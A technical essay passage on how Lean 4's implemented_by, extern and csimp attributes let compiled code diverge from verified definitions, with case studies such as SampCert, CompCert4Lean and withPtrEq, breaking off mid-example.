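The kernel accepts `declared 5 = 5` with the proof `rfl`, but a compiled program that calls `declared 5` gets 6. `implemented_by` could produce the same mismatch, but this code doesn't use it. `#eval` cannot show the mismatch in the same file, because the interpreter depends on code the compiler emits for each `extern` declaration. The programmer first has to compile the file into a shared library and load it.

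The pair also avoids the only check that `implemented_by` performs. If `declared` returned a `String`, Lean would reject `actual` as its implementation under `implemented_by`. With the pair, both C functions would still take and return a `lean_object *`, so neither Lean nor the C compiler would report an error. The program would then treat a number as a string.

Joining two Lean declarations in this way can be legitimate. Lean's own compiler has a function that registers `extern` declarations. It exports this function as `lean_add_extern`, and a declaration in another file imports that symbol. This lets the other file call a function that Lean compiles only later, which an ordinary import would not allow.

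Meiburg (2025), in *idea*, suggested guarding against unproved replacements with an option that would make `native_decide` reject computations that use `implemented_by` or `extern`. Eric Wieser objected that Lean could then no longer add natural numbers. Meiburg was willing to allow `extern` and ban only `implemented_by`, until Wieser pointed out that using `extern` with `export` gets around such a ban.

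### withEffects: an extern that agrees with its definition

An `extern` can also be harmless. Dorais (2025), in *Can this extern definition be used to prove False?*, asked about a function from his own projects, essentially this one:

```
@[never_extract, extern c inline "#3"]
def withEffects {α : Type u} {β : Type v}
    (a : α) (b : @& β) : α := a
```

The function returns `a` and ignores `b`. With an ordinary definition, the compiler could delete the computation of `b`, since the result doesn't depend on it. Dorais wanted that computation to happen because it may have effects in unsafe code. The compiler cannot analyse the inline pattern, so it has to assume that the C code uses `b`. The `never_extract` attribute stops the compiler from lifting the call out and evaluating it only once.

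The type arguments `α` and `β` count as 1 and 2 in the pattern, so `#3` is `a`. The generated C expression is therefore `a`, the same as the logical definition. Dorais proved `withEffects a b = a` by `rfl`, and the theorem also holds for the compiled code. In safe code `b` has no effects, so computing it doesn't change the result, although the program will hang if that computation never ends.

The borrow mark on `b` also matters because it leaves the caller responsible for releasing `b`. The C expression can't release it, since `b` doesn't appear in the pattern. Without the mark, the expression would own `b` and never free it, so calls could leak memory.

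If `#3` were changed to `#4`, the proof by `rfl` would still succeed, but compiled code would return `b`, possibly as a value of the wrong type. It would also treat the borrowed `b` as owned, so the program would later release `b` once too often, while nothing would release `a`.

Dorais had been marking the function `unsafe` and wondered whether he could stop. He accepted that a contradiction would need something like `native_decide`, because the kernel ignores `extern`. Robin Arnez then wrote what he was "pretty sure" was an equivalent function in plain Lean. It puts `a` and `b` into a pair and passes the pair to a second function, which returns the first component and which the compiler is not allowed to inline. Arnez argued that an ordinary safe definition raises no soundness concern, so neither should anything equivalent to it.

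### SampCert: 57 lines of C++ under a verified library

SampCert is a Lean library for differential privacy, a method of adding random noise to published statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. For its simplest form, take two databases *t* and *t′* that differ in one person's record. A randomized procedure *M* is ε-private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

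Pr[*M*(*t*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*t′*) ∈ *S*].

A small ε means the output is almost equally likely with or without that person's data. The guarantee depends on the noise having the right distribution, and earlier systems leaked data because they approximated that distribution with floating-point numbers. In *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024) avoid floating point and prove that their samplers follow the discrete Laplace and Gaussian distributions. Their library contains more than 12,000 lines of proof.

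SampCert's samplers are written in SLang, a small language inside Lean whose four primitive operations return a value, run a program and pass its result to another program, loop, and draw a random byte. In the logic, a SLang program is a function that takes a possible outcome and returns its probability. The random byte, for example, is the function that returns 1/256 for every byte. Lean cannot compile these functions because they return real numbers as classical mathematics defines them, so SampCert supplies C++ code through `extern`.

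The C++ function for the random byte ignores its argument, the outcome, and returns one byte read from `/dev/urandom`, the operating system's source of randomness. By design, it returns a sample where the logical definition returns a probability, so the two results never match. Instead, over many runs, each byte should appear as often as the probability assigned by the logical definition implies, independently of the bytes before it. As with `lean_nat_add`, Lean cannot prove this.

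SampCert keeps the unproved part to 57 lines of C++, with one function for each of its four primitives and a fifth that starts a program from outside. The random source produces bytes rather than integers in a given range because the conversion takes bit manipulation that is easy to get wrong. SampCert does the conversion in Lean, with a proof.

De Medeiros and colleagues explain that the external code cannot affect the soundness of the logic, so the privacy theorems stand. But they write that Lean "can make no formal guarantees about the runtime behavior of the compiled binary". If the C++ function always returned zero, the noise would be predictable and anyone could subtract it from the published figures, yet every theorem would still check. Even the short function they print doesn't test whether reading from `/dev/urandom` succeeded, and after a failed read it would return whatever happened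 to be in memory.

The trusted computing base includes the Lean compiler, the runtime, the C++ compiler and the operating system as well as the 57 lines. Amazon Web Services uses a different version for its deployed samplers, in which SampCert translates SLang into Dafny, another language designed for verification, and from there into Python. That version relies on the translators and the Python interpreter instead of the C++ functions. Amazon had deployed only the samplers, not the verified queries built on them. Neither version has a proof that the time a sampler takes reveals nothing about the noise, which de Medeiros and colleagues leave to future work.

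## How does csimp differ, and what does its proof cover?

SampCert's C++ functions are not terms of Lean's logic, so no theorem can compare them with the definitions they replace. If both versions of a function are ordinary Lean code, a programmer can prove that they are equal, and the `csimp` attribute makes the compiler act on the proof. The attribute goes on the theorem:

```
@[csimp] theorem slow_eq_fast : @slow = @fast := ...
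```

In code compiled after this line, the compiler replaces every use of `slow` with `fast`. The logical definition of `slow` and all the theorems about it stay the same.

### The form of the theorem

According to *Attributes*, a list of Lean's attributes with their documentation, the theorem must have no parameters and must equate two constants (names of existing declarations). The `@` stops Lean from filling in implicit arguments, so each side is the function as a whole. A theorem stating `slow n = fast n` for every `n` does not qualify, although it has the same content. A proof can get from that statement to the required one by function extensionality, the principle that two functions are equal if they give equal results on all arguments. Lean derives this principle from the standard axiom `Quot.sound`, so the axiom report for a `csimp` theorem usually includes `Quot.sound`.

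With theorems of this form, the compiler only has to look up each constant and replace it if it is the left side of a `csimp` theorem, without matching arguments or checking conditions. An equality that holds only for arrays below a certain size, for example, cannot be used as a `csimp` theorem.

Both constants in a `csimp` theorem must also use the same names for their universe levels, the parameters that set how large a type a general function accepts. Wieser (2023), in *csimp on recursors*, ran into this condition with `List.rec`, the recursor for lists, which the compiler could not translate. He wrote an equivalent function by pattern matching and proved the two equal, but Lean rejected the theorem with an error message giving the required form as `@f = @g`, which the theorem already had. Sebastian Ullrich found the naming condition in the code. Once the names matched and the function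 to be run was on the right-hand side, the theorem worked, and `#eval` could run an expression containing `List.rec`. So `csimp` can supply code for a definition that has none, as `implemented_by` can. Wieser noted that Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics in Lean, had managed to do a lot with such theorems for just the recursors of lists and natural numbers.

The kernel checks the equality but not the program after the swap, which it might reject. Miller (2025) pointed out that `csimp` replacement can produce terms that are no longer type correct. For instance, Lean may accept a value of type `Fin (slow 3)` where a function expects a `Fin 8`, because `slow 3` unfolds to 8. After the swap the type is `Fin (fast 3)`, and `fast 3` may equal 8 only by a theorem, which is not enough for the type checker. This does no harm at run time, since the compiler erases types, but it means users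 trust the compiler to carry out the swap properly.

### List.map and its replacement

Lean's library uses `csimp` mostly for functions on lists. `List.map` applies a function to every element of a list. Its definition, and that of its replacement `List.mapTR`, are essentially these, as Loogle, a search engine for Lean's library, and the Lean community's *Tail recursive implementations for List* give them:

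```
def map (f : α → β) : List α → List β
  | []      => []
  | a :: as => f a :: map f as

def loop (f : α → β) : List α → List β → List β
  | [],      bs => bs.reverse
  | a :: as, bs => loop f as (f a :: bs)

def mapTR (f : α → β) (as : List α) : List β :=
  loop f as []
```

`map` suits proofs by induction because it follows the structure of the list. When it runs, though, it cannot build the first cell of the result until the recursive call has produced the rest. Each unfinished call uses stack space, so a long enough list can overflow the stack and crash the program.

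`loop` stores the finished part of the result in its second argument, in reverse order. It is tail-recursive, meaning its recursive call is the last thing it does, so the compiler can turn that call into a jump that needs no extra stack. If `f` doubles a number, then for the list `[1, 2, 3]` the second argument is `[]`, then `[2]`, `[4, 2]` and `[6, 4, 2]`, and the final step reverses it to `[2, 4, 6]`.

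To prove `map` and `mapTR` equal, one needs a statement about `loop` that covers every value of the second argument, because that argument changes at each call. The library's lemma is:

```
loop f as bs = bs.reverse ++ map f as
```

The `++` joins two lists. The proof is by induction on `as`. If `as` is empty, both sides are `bs.reverse`. For a list `a :: as`, assume that the lemma holds for `as` with any second argument. Then:

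```
loop f (a :: as) bs
  = loop f as (f a :: bs)              -- definition of loop
  = (f a :: bs).reverse ++ map f as    -- induction hypothesis
  = bs.reverse ++ (f a :: map f as)    -- reversing puts f a last
  = bs.reverse ++ map f (a :: as)      -- definition of map
```

Setting `bs` to the empty list gives `mapTR f as = map f as`. Function extensionality turns this into the theorem `@map = @mapTR`, which carries the `csimp` attribute.

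A programmer can use the simple definition of `map` to prove by induction that it preserves the length of a list. The equality theorem extends this result to `mapTR`, which the compiled program calls. `mapTR` goes over the data twice, the second time to reverse the result, but its stack use doesn't depend on the length of the list. The theorem doesn't cover these differences in time and stack use. In the logic, two functions are equal if they return the same values, however much time or memory they take, so a `csimp` theorem could also replace a fast function with a slow one.

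### Only later code changes

The compiler applies a `csimp` theorem only to code that it compiles after the theorem. For example, `List.sum` adds up a list using `List.foldr`, which has a tail-recursive replacement. If Lean compiles `sum` before it reaches the theorem about `foldr`, the code for `sum` keeps calling the original `foldr`, even in programs written later.

Lean's *Init.Data.List.Impl*, the file with most of these replacements, deals with this by defining such functions a second time. `List.sumTR` has the same definition as `List.sum`, but Lean compiles it after the theorem about `foldr`, and another `csimp` theorem then replaces `sum` with `sumTR`. `prod`, `zip`, `rotateLeft` and several others work the same way.

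The file also marks the definitions it replaces as `noncomputable`. Code that needs one of them before its replacement is available then fails to compile, whereas previously it would have run the slow version without warning. According to Lean's documentation, a linter (a check that reports doubtful code) called `csimpNoncomputable` warns when a `csimp` theorem replaces a definition without that marking. Recursors and structure projections are exempt because they cannot be marked. The linter is on when the developers build Lean itself but off by default for everyone else. In an ordinary project, one function may run the replacement while another, compiled before the replacement was available, runs the original. Their results agree as long as the theorem is true and both pieces of code behave as their definitions do, so the usual problem is slow code or a stack overflow.

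### The three attributes compared

`csimp` is the only one of the three that requires a proof, but it still leaves something to trust.

| | Proof required | Unsafe or foreign target | Trusted in addition to the compilers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `implemented_by` | None. Lean compares the types. | Unsafe functions allowed | The implementation agrees with the definition |
| `extern` | None. Lean does not check the foreign code's type. | Foreign functions allowed | The foreign function agrees with the definition, has the right signature and handles memory correctly |
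| `csimp` | The two constants are equal | A theorem cannot mention an unsafe function or name a C function, but the target may be a Lean definition with an `extern` attribute | The axioms behind the proof are true, and every unproved replacement used by the target is correct |

### A proved replacement can lead to an unproved one

The equality in a `csimp` theorem relates two logical definitions. If the target has an `implemented_by` or `extern` attribute of its own, the program runs code that the theorem does not describe:

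```
def two : Nat := 2

@[implemented_by two]
def fast : Nat := 1

def slow : Nat := 1

@[csimp] theorem slow_eq_fast : @slow = @fast := rfl
```

The theorem is true, and its proof uses no axioms. But the compiler replaces `slow` with `fast` and then `fast` with `two`, so a program that prints `slow` prints 2.

A milder form of this occurs throughout the list library. `List.filterMap` applies a function to each element of a list and keeps the results, skipping elements for which the function returns no value. Its definition uses only lists, but its replacement, `List.filterMapTR`, collects the values in an array. The proof that the two agree uses the logical definition of an array, while the compiled program adds elements with a C function. A program that calls `List.filterMap` therefore depends on the array code in Lean's runtime, even if its source never uses arrays. That code is in constant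 use and probably reliable, but the `csimp` proof doesn't cover it.

### Wieser's hidden axiom

A `csimp` theorem is also only as good as the assumptions behind it. Wieser (2025), in *Axioms used by csimp are not reported*, posted an example in March 2025, which amounts to this:

```
axiom cheating : False

def one := 1
def bad_one := 2

@[csimp] theorem oops : one = bad_one := cheating.elim

theorem ohno : one = 2 := by native_decide
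```

The axiom `cheating` is an assumed proof of `False`, which implies every statement, including that 1 equals 2. Lean accepts `oops` as a `csimp` theorem because it has the correct form. To prove `ohno`, `native_decide` compiles a test of whether `one` equals 2. The compiler replaces `one` with `bad_one`, the test returns true, and Lean accepts the false theorem.

`#print axioms` would list `cheating` for `oops`. For `ohno`, it listed only `Lean.ofReduceBool`, the axiom that every `native_decide` proof used at the time. The command follows the names in a proof, and the proof of `ohno` contained neither `oops` nor `cheating`, because the false axiom had affected the result only through the compiler.

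In reply to Wieser, Kim Morrison suggested banning nonstandard axioms in `csimp` theorems. Wieser preferred a warning that such a theorem is no safer than `implemented_by`. A ban would force people who had left a proof for later, with `sorry` in its place, to switch to `implemented_by`, which requires no proof. Morrison agreed about the warning but thought it should ignore `sorry`. Wieser considered this a loophole, because an author could then believe that a theorem was complete when its missing proof was behind a `csimp`. Morrison replied that `sorry` should never reach a project's main branch anyway, though some projects work differently.

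Wieser filed the problem as issue 7463 in Lean's repository. In a related discussion, Morrison called it fixable but low priority. Two months later, Rute (2025) asked in *Using `native_decide` to prove False?* for ways to prove `False` with that tactic, and Bhavik Mehta named issue 7463 as one.

It is unclear whether the developers have fixed the issue since. The change to `native_decide` in Lean 4.29 doesn't appear to fix it, because none of the steps that Lean's documentation lists for the new mechanism collects the axioms behind the `csimp` theorems that the compiler used. The report for `ohno` would now contain an axiom named after `ohno`, but presumably still omit `cheating`. *Attributes* does warn that one can use `unsafe` or axioms such as `sorryAx` to register an unsound `csimp` theorem.

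### An unsafe definition in place of a theorem

The mention of `unsafe` in that warning refers to a way of avoiding the proof altogether. In Lean, a proof of a proposition is a value whose type is that proposition, so a programmer can also write one with `def`, and an unsafe `def` can refer to itself. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, used this in May 2025 to make compiled code treat false as true:

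```
def lie : Bool := false
@[local csimp] unsafe def lie_eq : lie = true := lie_eq
```

`lie_eq`, the supposed proof of `lie = true`, is defined as itself. No theorem could have this proof, but Lean accepted the definition for `csimp` and compiled later uses of `lie` to `true`. Even checking `lie_eq` directly reveals no axiom. `local` limits the attribute to one section of the file, so a later check for the attribute finds nothing, but code compiled within the section keeps the replacement.

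The same loophole came up in December 2025 for an honest purpose. In *Hybrid of `csimp` and `implemented_by`*, cmlsharp (2025) wanted to replace functions on arrays with faster versions whose correctness depends on a true assumption that can't be proved in Lean. Jakub Nowak suggested an unsafe `csimp` theorem, then found that Lean doesn't allow unsafe theorems but that an unsafe `def` worked. The type of such a definition can mention an unsafe function, so this also gets around the restriction on targets. Lean's documentation for `implemented_by` says that `csimp` doesn't work for unsafe implementations. That is true for theorems but wasn't for definitions when Nowak tried one, though later versions may have closed the gap. Someone reviewing a project therefore has to check both the axioms and what each `csimp` attribute is attached to.

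### CompCert4Lean

CompCert is a C compiler, written in the proof assistant Rocq, with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C program allows. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a port of the verified part to Lean. One expert and many AI coding agents completed the port in about six weeks. It has 391,963 lines of Lean in 173 modules.

The agents first chose definitions that were easy to reason about, but the resulting compiler was too slow to finish practical test runs on some programs. Wang and colleagues then had agents speed it up without changing the logical definitions or the existing proofs, using `csimp` where it was suitable. Their example concerns the interference graph, which records which variables cannot share a register. The graph is an array that holds a set of neighbours for each variable. The original code updated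 one entry and then read another from the old version of the array, so Lean had to copy the whole array before the update. The faster code reads both entries first, so Lean can update the array in place. The two versions are equal by definition, so the proof of equality is trivial.

After this work, the port takes about 2.2 times as long as the original CompCert to compile a set of small test programs. The programs it produces run at practically the same speed as CompCert's.

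Wang and colleagues argue that each `csimp` replacement "adds no trust beyond the Lean compiler", because it comes with a proof of equality. *Type Checking in Lean 4* implicitly agrees, since it lists `extern` and `implemented_by` among the things users of a compiled program trust, but not `csimp`. Carneiro, however, groups `csimp` with those two as ways of extending the compiler, and objects that anyone who trusts native evaluation trusts an unbounded set of such extensions. Henrik Böving replied that the set can be small for a particular tool. For example, the `bv_decide` tactic uses only replacements in Lean's core library, which people can review. Whether the argument for CompCert4Lean succeeds likewise depends on which replacements CompCert4Lean uses and what their targets call.

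The order of compilation causes no problems. Code compiled before a `csimp` theorem runs the original definition, which is slower but is the one the compiler's correctness proof describes.

Hidden axioms are also unlikely. Wang and colleagues audited 75,348 declarations in the project and everything they depend on, and found only Lean's three standard axioms. Checking only the final correctness theorem could have missed a false axiom behind a `csimp` theorem, as the report for `ohno` did, but auditing every declaration should have covered the `csimp` theorems themselves. The audit would not detect an unsafe definition like Carneiro's, which uses no axioms. Kernel checking rules out such definitions, and Wang and colleagues state that the kernel checked the equality proofs.

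The claim is less secure when the replacement calls other code. If a replacement uses arrays where the original used lists, the program also depends on the C functions for arrays, which belong to Lean's runtime, not its compiler. Wang and colleagues already list the runtime in their trusted computing base, so the list does not get longer, but "beyond the Lean compiler" is too narrow a description. This question doesn't arise for the interference graph, since both versions use an array. An `extern` or `implemented_by` attribute in the project's own code would add to what users must trust, and an axiom audit cannot rule one out, because axiom reports do not list replacements.

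Tests provide some evidence on this point, since they run the compiled code with all its replacements. Wang and colleagues compared the port with the original CompCert on more than 18,800 programs at each of two optimization levels. For every program, the intermediate forms were identical after each of nine stages. They also ran 202 functions on 37.4 million inputs, and the results were bit-for-bit identical. When they deliberately introduced errors into the stages, the comparison detected all of them. The comparison of intermediate forms stops before register allocation, the step that uses an interference graph. For that step, CompCert4Lean has a verified checker that examines the allocator's output, so it should reject the compilation if a bad replacement makes that output wrong. However, the checker is also compiled Lean code and depends on the same compiler and runtime.

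## What can be shown when equality cannot be proved outright?

CompCert4Lean could use `csimp` because its faster code was equal to the original in the logic. Other optimizations are correct only because of facts about the machine. A comparison can return true as soon as it finds both arguments at the same address, because one address holds one object. A loop over an array can count with a machine integer, because no array in memory is too long for one. Lean's logic has no addresses, and it includes arrays too long for any computer, so a programmer cannot prove the equality that `csimp` requires. The obvious alternative, `implemented_by`, requires no proof, but a programmer can still prove most of the argument and assume only the fact about the machine.

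### withPtrEq

Selsam, Hudon and de Moura (2020), in *Sealing Pointer-Based Optimizations Behind Pure Functions*, developed such a method for address comparisons while Lean 4 was still in preparation. They were concerned with the large terms that proof assistants produce, in which several parts often point to the same object in memory. A program that cannot compare addresses has to process that object again each time it reaches it. Some proofs in Lean's mathematics library had 20,000 nodes counting each shared object once, and 2.5 billion counting every occurrence.

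A safe function cannot simply report whether two addresses match because, as with `sameObject`, equal arguments could then give different answers. The function `withPtrEq` compares addresses without letting the outcome affect its result:

```
def withPtrEq (x y : α) (k : Unit → Bool)
    (h : x = y → k () = true) : Bool := k ()
```

Here `k` is a delayed computation, usually a slow equality test on `x` and `y`. In the logic, `withPtrEq` just runs `k`. The compiled code first compares the addresses of `x` and `y`, returns true if they match, and runs `k` only if they don't. The last argument, `h`, is a proof that `k` returns true whenever `x` equals `y`.

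Selsam and colleagues argue informally that the two versions always agree. If the addresses differ, both run `k`. If the addresses match, the compiled code returns true, so the argument has to show that `k ()` is also true. Two live objects at the same address are equal, so `x = y`, and `h` then gives `k () = true`. Only the statement about live objects comes from outside the logic. They considered this a negligible addition to what users trust, because the runtime already relied on it.

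Requiring the proof `h` would have prevented the NaN mistake described earlier. One can prove that `as = bs` implies `(as == bs) = true` for arrays of natural numbers, but not for arrays of floats. Lean would therefore reject the use of `withPtrEq` on floats, although it accepts the same shortcut under `implemented_by`.

The compiler does not use the proof `h` to decide how to optimize. In *how does "proofs for performance and profit" work?*, a discussion started by Fabian (2021), Sebastian Ullrich explained that all the compiler can do with proofs is recognize and remove them. A programmer had written the fast code by hand in unsafe Lean, assuming that callers would have to supply the proof.

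### A tower of shared terms

The example that Selsam and colleagues use is a small language of sums:

```
inductive Term where
  | one : Term
  | add : Term → Term → Term

def tower : Nat → Term
  | 0     => .one
  | n + 1 => let t := tower n; .add t t
```

Each level of a tower points twice to the level below, so `tower n` has `n + 1` nodes in memory but 2^(n+1) − 1 nodes when written out as a tree. For `tower 30`, that is 31 nodes in memory and about 2.1 billion in the tree.

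An ordinary equality test compares the left halves of two terms and then the right halves. If it compares `tower 30` with itself, it does the same work twice at every level and makes about 2.1 billion calls. If the test is wrapped in `withPtrEq`, the program immediately detects that both arguments are the same object.

However, a single check at the top doesn't help when two different `add` nodes both point to the same tower. The nodes' addresses differ, so the program falls back on the ordinary test and again takes exponential time. Comparing addresses at every recursive call solves this, but it makes `h` harder to supply, because `h` must prove that the function returns true on equal arguments while the function is still being defined. Selsam and colleagues therefore have the function return a `Decidable (x = y)` instead of a plain Boolean. This type contains either a proof that the terms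 are equal or a proof that they differ. Each recursive call thus returns the proof that `withPtrEq` needs, and erasure removes it from the compiled program.

If a program builds two equal towers separately, they have no addresses in common, and even the recursive check takes exponential time. `shareCommon` handles this case by rebuilding the term at run time so that equal parts become a single object. In the logic it returns its argument unchanged, so `shareCommon x = x` holds by definition. The caller does not have to prove anything, but users have to trust the runtime's code for it.

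Another function, `withPtrAddr`, passes the address of an object to a computation `k` as a number, which is always 0 in the logic. Selsam and colleagues require the result of `k` to have a type with at most one value, so the address cannot affect it. This still allows a cache to use addresses to decide where to store results, provided that each stored result comes with a proof that it is correct. Lean now requires a direct proof that `k` gives the same result for every address. *Init.Util* also has `withIsExclusive`, which passes `k` a value indicating whether an object has only one reference. The caller must prove that `k` returns the same result either way.

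### What the measurements found

Selsam and colleagues timed eight versions of a function that evaluates a term by counting each `one` as 1. Seven used a cache so that a shared part would need evaluating only once. To look up a term in a cache, a program computes a hash, a number that tells it where to look, and then compares the term with the entries there. The ordinary way to compute a hash is to go through the whole tree, so some versions stored a hash in each node when they built it.

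| Version | One shared tower | Two equal towers built separately |
|---|---|---|
| No cache, or a cache with slow equality, slow hashing or both (four versions) | Exponential | Exponential |
| Cache with address comparisons and stored hashes | Linear | Exponential |
| The same, after `shareCommon` | Linear | Linear |
| Cache organized by address, with or without `shareCommon` (two versions) | Linear | Linear |

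Neither fast equality nor fast hashing helped without the other, because either slow step alone takes exponential time. The measurements are good evidence about how running time grows with sharing, but the towers were built as a worst case, so the results don't show how much an ordinary program would gain.

### Equal addresses, unequal values

The assumption that objects at the same address are equal turned out to be false for some values. In a report on Lean's issue tracker, gebner, in *Add a safe wrapper around ptrEq*, gave this counterexample:

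```
withPtrEq Bool Empty (fun _ => false) (by simp)
```

The two values being compared are the types `Bool` and `Empty`, which provably differ because `Bool` has two values and `Empty` has none. The condition `h` only concerns the case where they are equal, so it holds trivially. Kernel reduction follows the definition and gives false, but `#eval` gave true. The compiler had erased both types and replaced them with the same placeholder, so the address comparison succeeded.

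The same thing happened with the pairs `(Bool, 1)` and `(Empty, 1)`. Erasing the types made the pairs look identical, so the compiler, which avoids computing the same thing twice, built one object for both. Erasing proofs does not cause this problem, because Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal.

The Lean compiler now handles this by rejecting a use of `withPtrEq` unless it can check that values of the type cannot contain types or functions that return types. The check passes for `List Nat` but not for `List β` with an unknown `β`, since `β` could stand for a type whose values are types. General-purpose helpers therefore cannot call `withPtrEq` directly. One of them, `withPtrEqDecEq`, instead takes `withPtrEq` as an argument, together with a proof that it returns `k ()`, so the compiler can run the check where the type is known. Another version, `withPtrEqUnsafe`, skips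 the check, but only unsafe code may call it.

The functions `withPtrAddr` and `withIsExclusive` didn't have this weakness. Their proofs covered every number or Boolean that the runtime could pass to `k`, so it didn't matter whether equal addresses implied equal objects.

The argument for `withPtrEq` also requires both objects to be live. Once the runtime frees an object, it can put another at the same address, so a reference-counting mistake could make the comparison wrong. The release notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026) describe such a mistake. If a program created enough references to one object, the object's 32-bit reference count overflowed, and the runtime could then free memory still in use. Triggering the bug required deliberately constructed input and at least 18 GB of free memory, so it is unlikely to affect an ordinary comparison. Users of `withPtrEq` still depend on the runtime being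 correct, as they already did for other reasons.

### Assuming that an array fits

A second method handles functions on arrays. A loop that counts with natural numbers has to allow for numbers of any size, so it runs faster with a `USize`, an unsigned integer as wide as the machine's word, usually 64 bits. The largest 64-bit value is 2^64 − 1, and adding 1 to it gives 0. If an array had exactly 2^64 elements, its size as a `USize` would be 0, and a loop that relied on that size would stop before the first element.

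In the logic, an array can be as long as any list, and the fast loop and the reference version differ on a long enough array. A `csimp` theorem equating them would therefore be false. But no array that long can exist in memory. On a 64-bit machine, each element of an `Array` takes up eight bytes and there are at most 2^64 byte addresses, so an array has fewer than 2^61 elements.

In December 2025, cmlsharp described a way to prove the equality for arrays that fit. For a function `total` that adds up an array, the pattern looks roughly like this, with the function bodies left out:

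```
def Fits (xs : Array Nat) : Prop := xs.size < USize.size

def fast (xs : Array Nat) (h : Fits xs) : Nat := ...

unsafe def assumeFits (xs : Array Nat) : Fits xs := lcProof
unsafe def fastUnsafe (xs : Array Nat) : Nat :=
  fast xs (assumeFits xs)

@[implemented_by fastUnsafe]
def total (xs : Array Nat) : Nat := ...

theorem fast_eq (xs : Array Nat) (h : Fits xs) :
    total xs = fast xs h := ...
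```

`USize.size` is the number of values a `USize` can hold. `fast` is ordinary Lean code that takes a proof that the array fits, so theorems can mention it. `lcProof` is a constant that serves as a proof of any proposition, so only unsafe code may use it. `fastUnsafe` just calls `fast` with `lcProof` in place of a real proof that the array fits, and erasure removes that argument from the running program. The theorem at the end, which is safe and does not use `lcProof`, proves that `total` and `fast` agree on every array that fits.

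The outline that cmlsharp posted has a single named assumption, without arguments, for several functions to share. If a programmer filled it in as "every array has fewer than `USize.size` elements", the theorem would be worthless. Lean can prove that `Array.replicate (2^64) 0` has 2^64 elements, so the assumption is false in the logic. Any two functions can be proved equal from a false assumption. An assumption about one array at a time, as in `Fits`, avoids this problem.

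### Which functions have such a proof?

cmlsharp was writing scans, which are like folds but return all the intermediate results. For example, a scan that adds up `[1, 2, 3]` from 0 gives `[0, 1, 3, 6]`. `Array.scanl` works from the left and `Array.scanr` from the right, and `Array.scanlM` and `Array.scanrM` also allow effects at each step. cmlsharp had proved the conditional equality for early versions of `scanl` and `scanr`, but later changes to the code broke the proof. By the end of December the proof for `scanlM` worked. `scanrM` was harder because its fast version differs more from the reference version.

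Part of the difficulty was that Lean's automated tactics had few lemmas about `USize`. Jakub Nowak looked at the corresponding proof for `Array.foldlM` in Lean's core library and soon gave up. He also asked whether Lean's main libraries contained any proof about a function named in `implemented_by`, and cmlsharp didn't know of one.

*Adding scan combinators to batteries* (cmlsharp, 2025) proposed the scans on 28 December for Batteries, a community library that extends Lean's standard library. Batteries now has `Array.scanlM`, with a private function, `scanlMFast`, attached by `implemented_by`. Its theorems relating `Array.scanlM` to the scan on lists describe the reference definition, so they would hold whatever `scanlMFast` did. It is unclear whether the conditional proof also became part of the library. Lean's core library has since incorporated scans for lists (Lean, *Init.Data.List.Scan.Basic*),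 but these don't need an assumption about array size. There is no clear sign that core has adopted the pattern for its own array functions.

### What is left to trust

With a bare `implemented_by`, a reviewer has to compare two whole functions and judge whether they agree on every input. With the conditional proof, the reviewer just has to accept that real arrays fit and check that the function in the attribute is the proved one with only that assumption added. cmlsharp blamed a recent bug in `Array.foldl` and related functions on the lack of such proofs. The theorem does not cover any C functions that the fast loop calls, such as the one in Lean's runtime behind `Array.usize`, which gives an array's size.

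Lean also does not require the conditional theorem. If someone deletes it, or changes the attribute to name another function of the same type, the program still compiles. Nowak's variant links the theorem to the replacement more closely by putting `csimp` on an unsafe definition. The definition states that the reference function equals the function that will run, and its body derives this from the theorem and the assumption. Nowak preferred this variant because readers can see that a proof almost exists. They still have to check that `lcProof` is the only gap and that the definition is not circular like Carneiro's `lie_eq`.

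`withPtrEq` is stricter because safe code cannot call it without the proof. Lean's developers have to get one replacement right, including the check on types, and the kernel then checks the condition for each new use. Selsam and colleagues contrast this with work in the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) by Braibant and colleagues, who replaced an equality test with an address comparison when they translated their program to OCaml. Their version was correct only if no code used the ordinary OCaml constructors directly, and Coq could not check that. `withPtrEq` needs no such rule for the rest of the program. However, it covers fewer cases, because it suits shortcuts that depend on object addresses, whereas the conditional pattern can work with any assumption that a programmer can state in Lean.

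## How can a program with a valid proof run unverified behaviour?

Lean rejects a call to `withPtrEq` that comes without its proof. A bare `implemented_by` only has to pass a comparison of types, so a file can contain a true theorem about a function and still compile to a program that violates it. This short program about a bank balance does so:

```
def withdrawImpl (balance amount : Nat) : Nat :=
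  balance + amount

@[implemented_by withdrawImpl]
def withdraw (balance amount : Nat) : Nat :=
  balance - amount

theorem withdraw_le (balance amount : Nat) :
    withdraw balance amount ≤ balance :=
  Nat.sub_le balance amount

#print axioms withdraw_le

def main : IO Unit :=
  IO.println (withdraw 100 30)
```

According to the theorem, a withdrawal never increases the account balance. The proof is valid, but the compiled program prints 130.

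### What the kernel checks and what the program runs

The kernel checks `withdrawImpl` and `withdraw` separately. Each takes two natural numbers and returns one, and the kernel accepts both. To check the theorem, it unfolds `withdraw balance amount` to `balance - amount`. The library theorem `Nat.sub_le` proves that this is at most `balance`. This holds even if the amount exceeds the balance, because subtraction on natural numbers then gives 0.

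The axiom report is `'withdraw_le' does not depend on any axioms`, the best possible result. It is accurate, because none of the terms behind the proof contains the name `withdrawImpl`. Running `lean4checker` as a further check, as the Lean Language Reference recommends, would not help here, because the tool sends the same stored terms through the kernel again.

When the compiler translates `main`, it replaces the call to `withdraw` with a call to `withdrawImpl`, so the program computes 100 + 30. The two functions return the same result only when the amount is 0.

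None of this makes the logic inconsistent. `withdrawImpl` is an ordinary Lean function, so one can even prove in the same file that it breaks the bound:

```
theorem impl_exceeds : ¬ withdrawImpl 100 30 ≤ 100 := by decide
```

Both theorems are true because they are about different functions. Anyone who trusts the compiled program because of `withdraw_le` is also assuming, falsely, that the two functions are equal. `csimp` would have required a proof of that equality, which does not exist.

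The mismatch does no harm to proofs either. In *Array.anyM is inconsistent*, Yoshida (2023) reported a mismatch in Lean's array library and asked whether people should stop using arrays in proofs, since so many basic array functions have replacements. Tomas Skrivan answered that, without `native_decide`, using arrays in a proof is just using lists with slightly different functions. A mathematician who never runs `withdraw` can therefore rely on every theorem about it, unless the proof uses `native_decide`, which would bring in the 130.

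### Callers without an attribute

Suppose another file imports `withdraw` and uses it to pay a list of bills:

```
def payAll (balance : Nat) : List Nat → Nat
  | [] => balance
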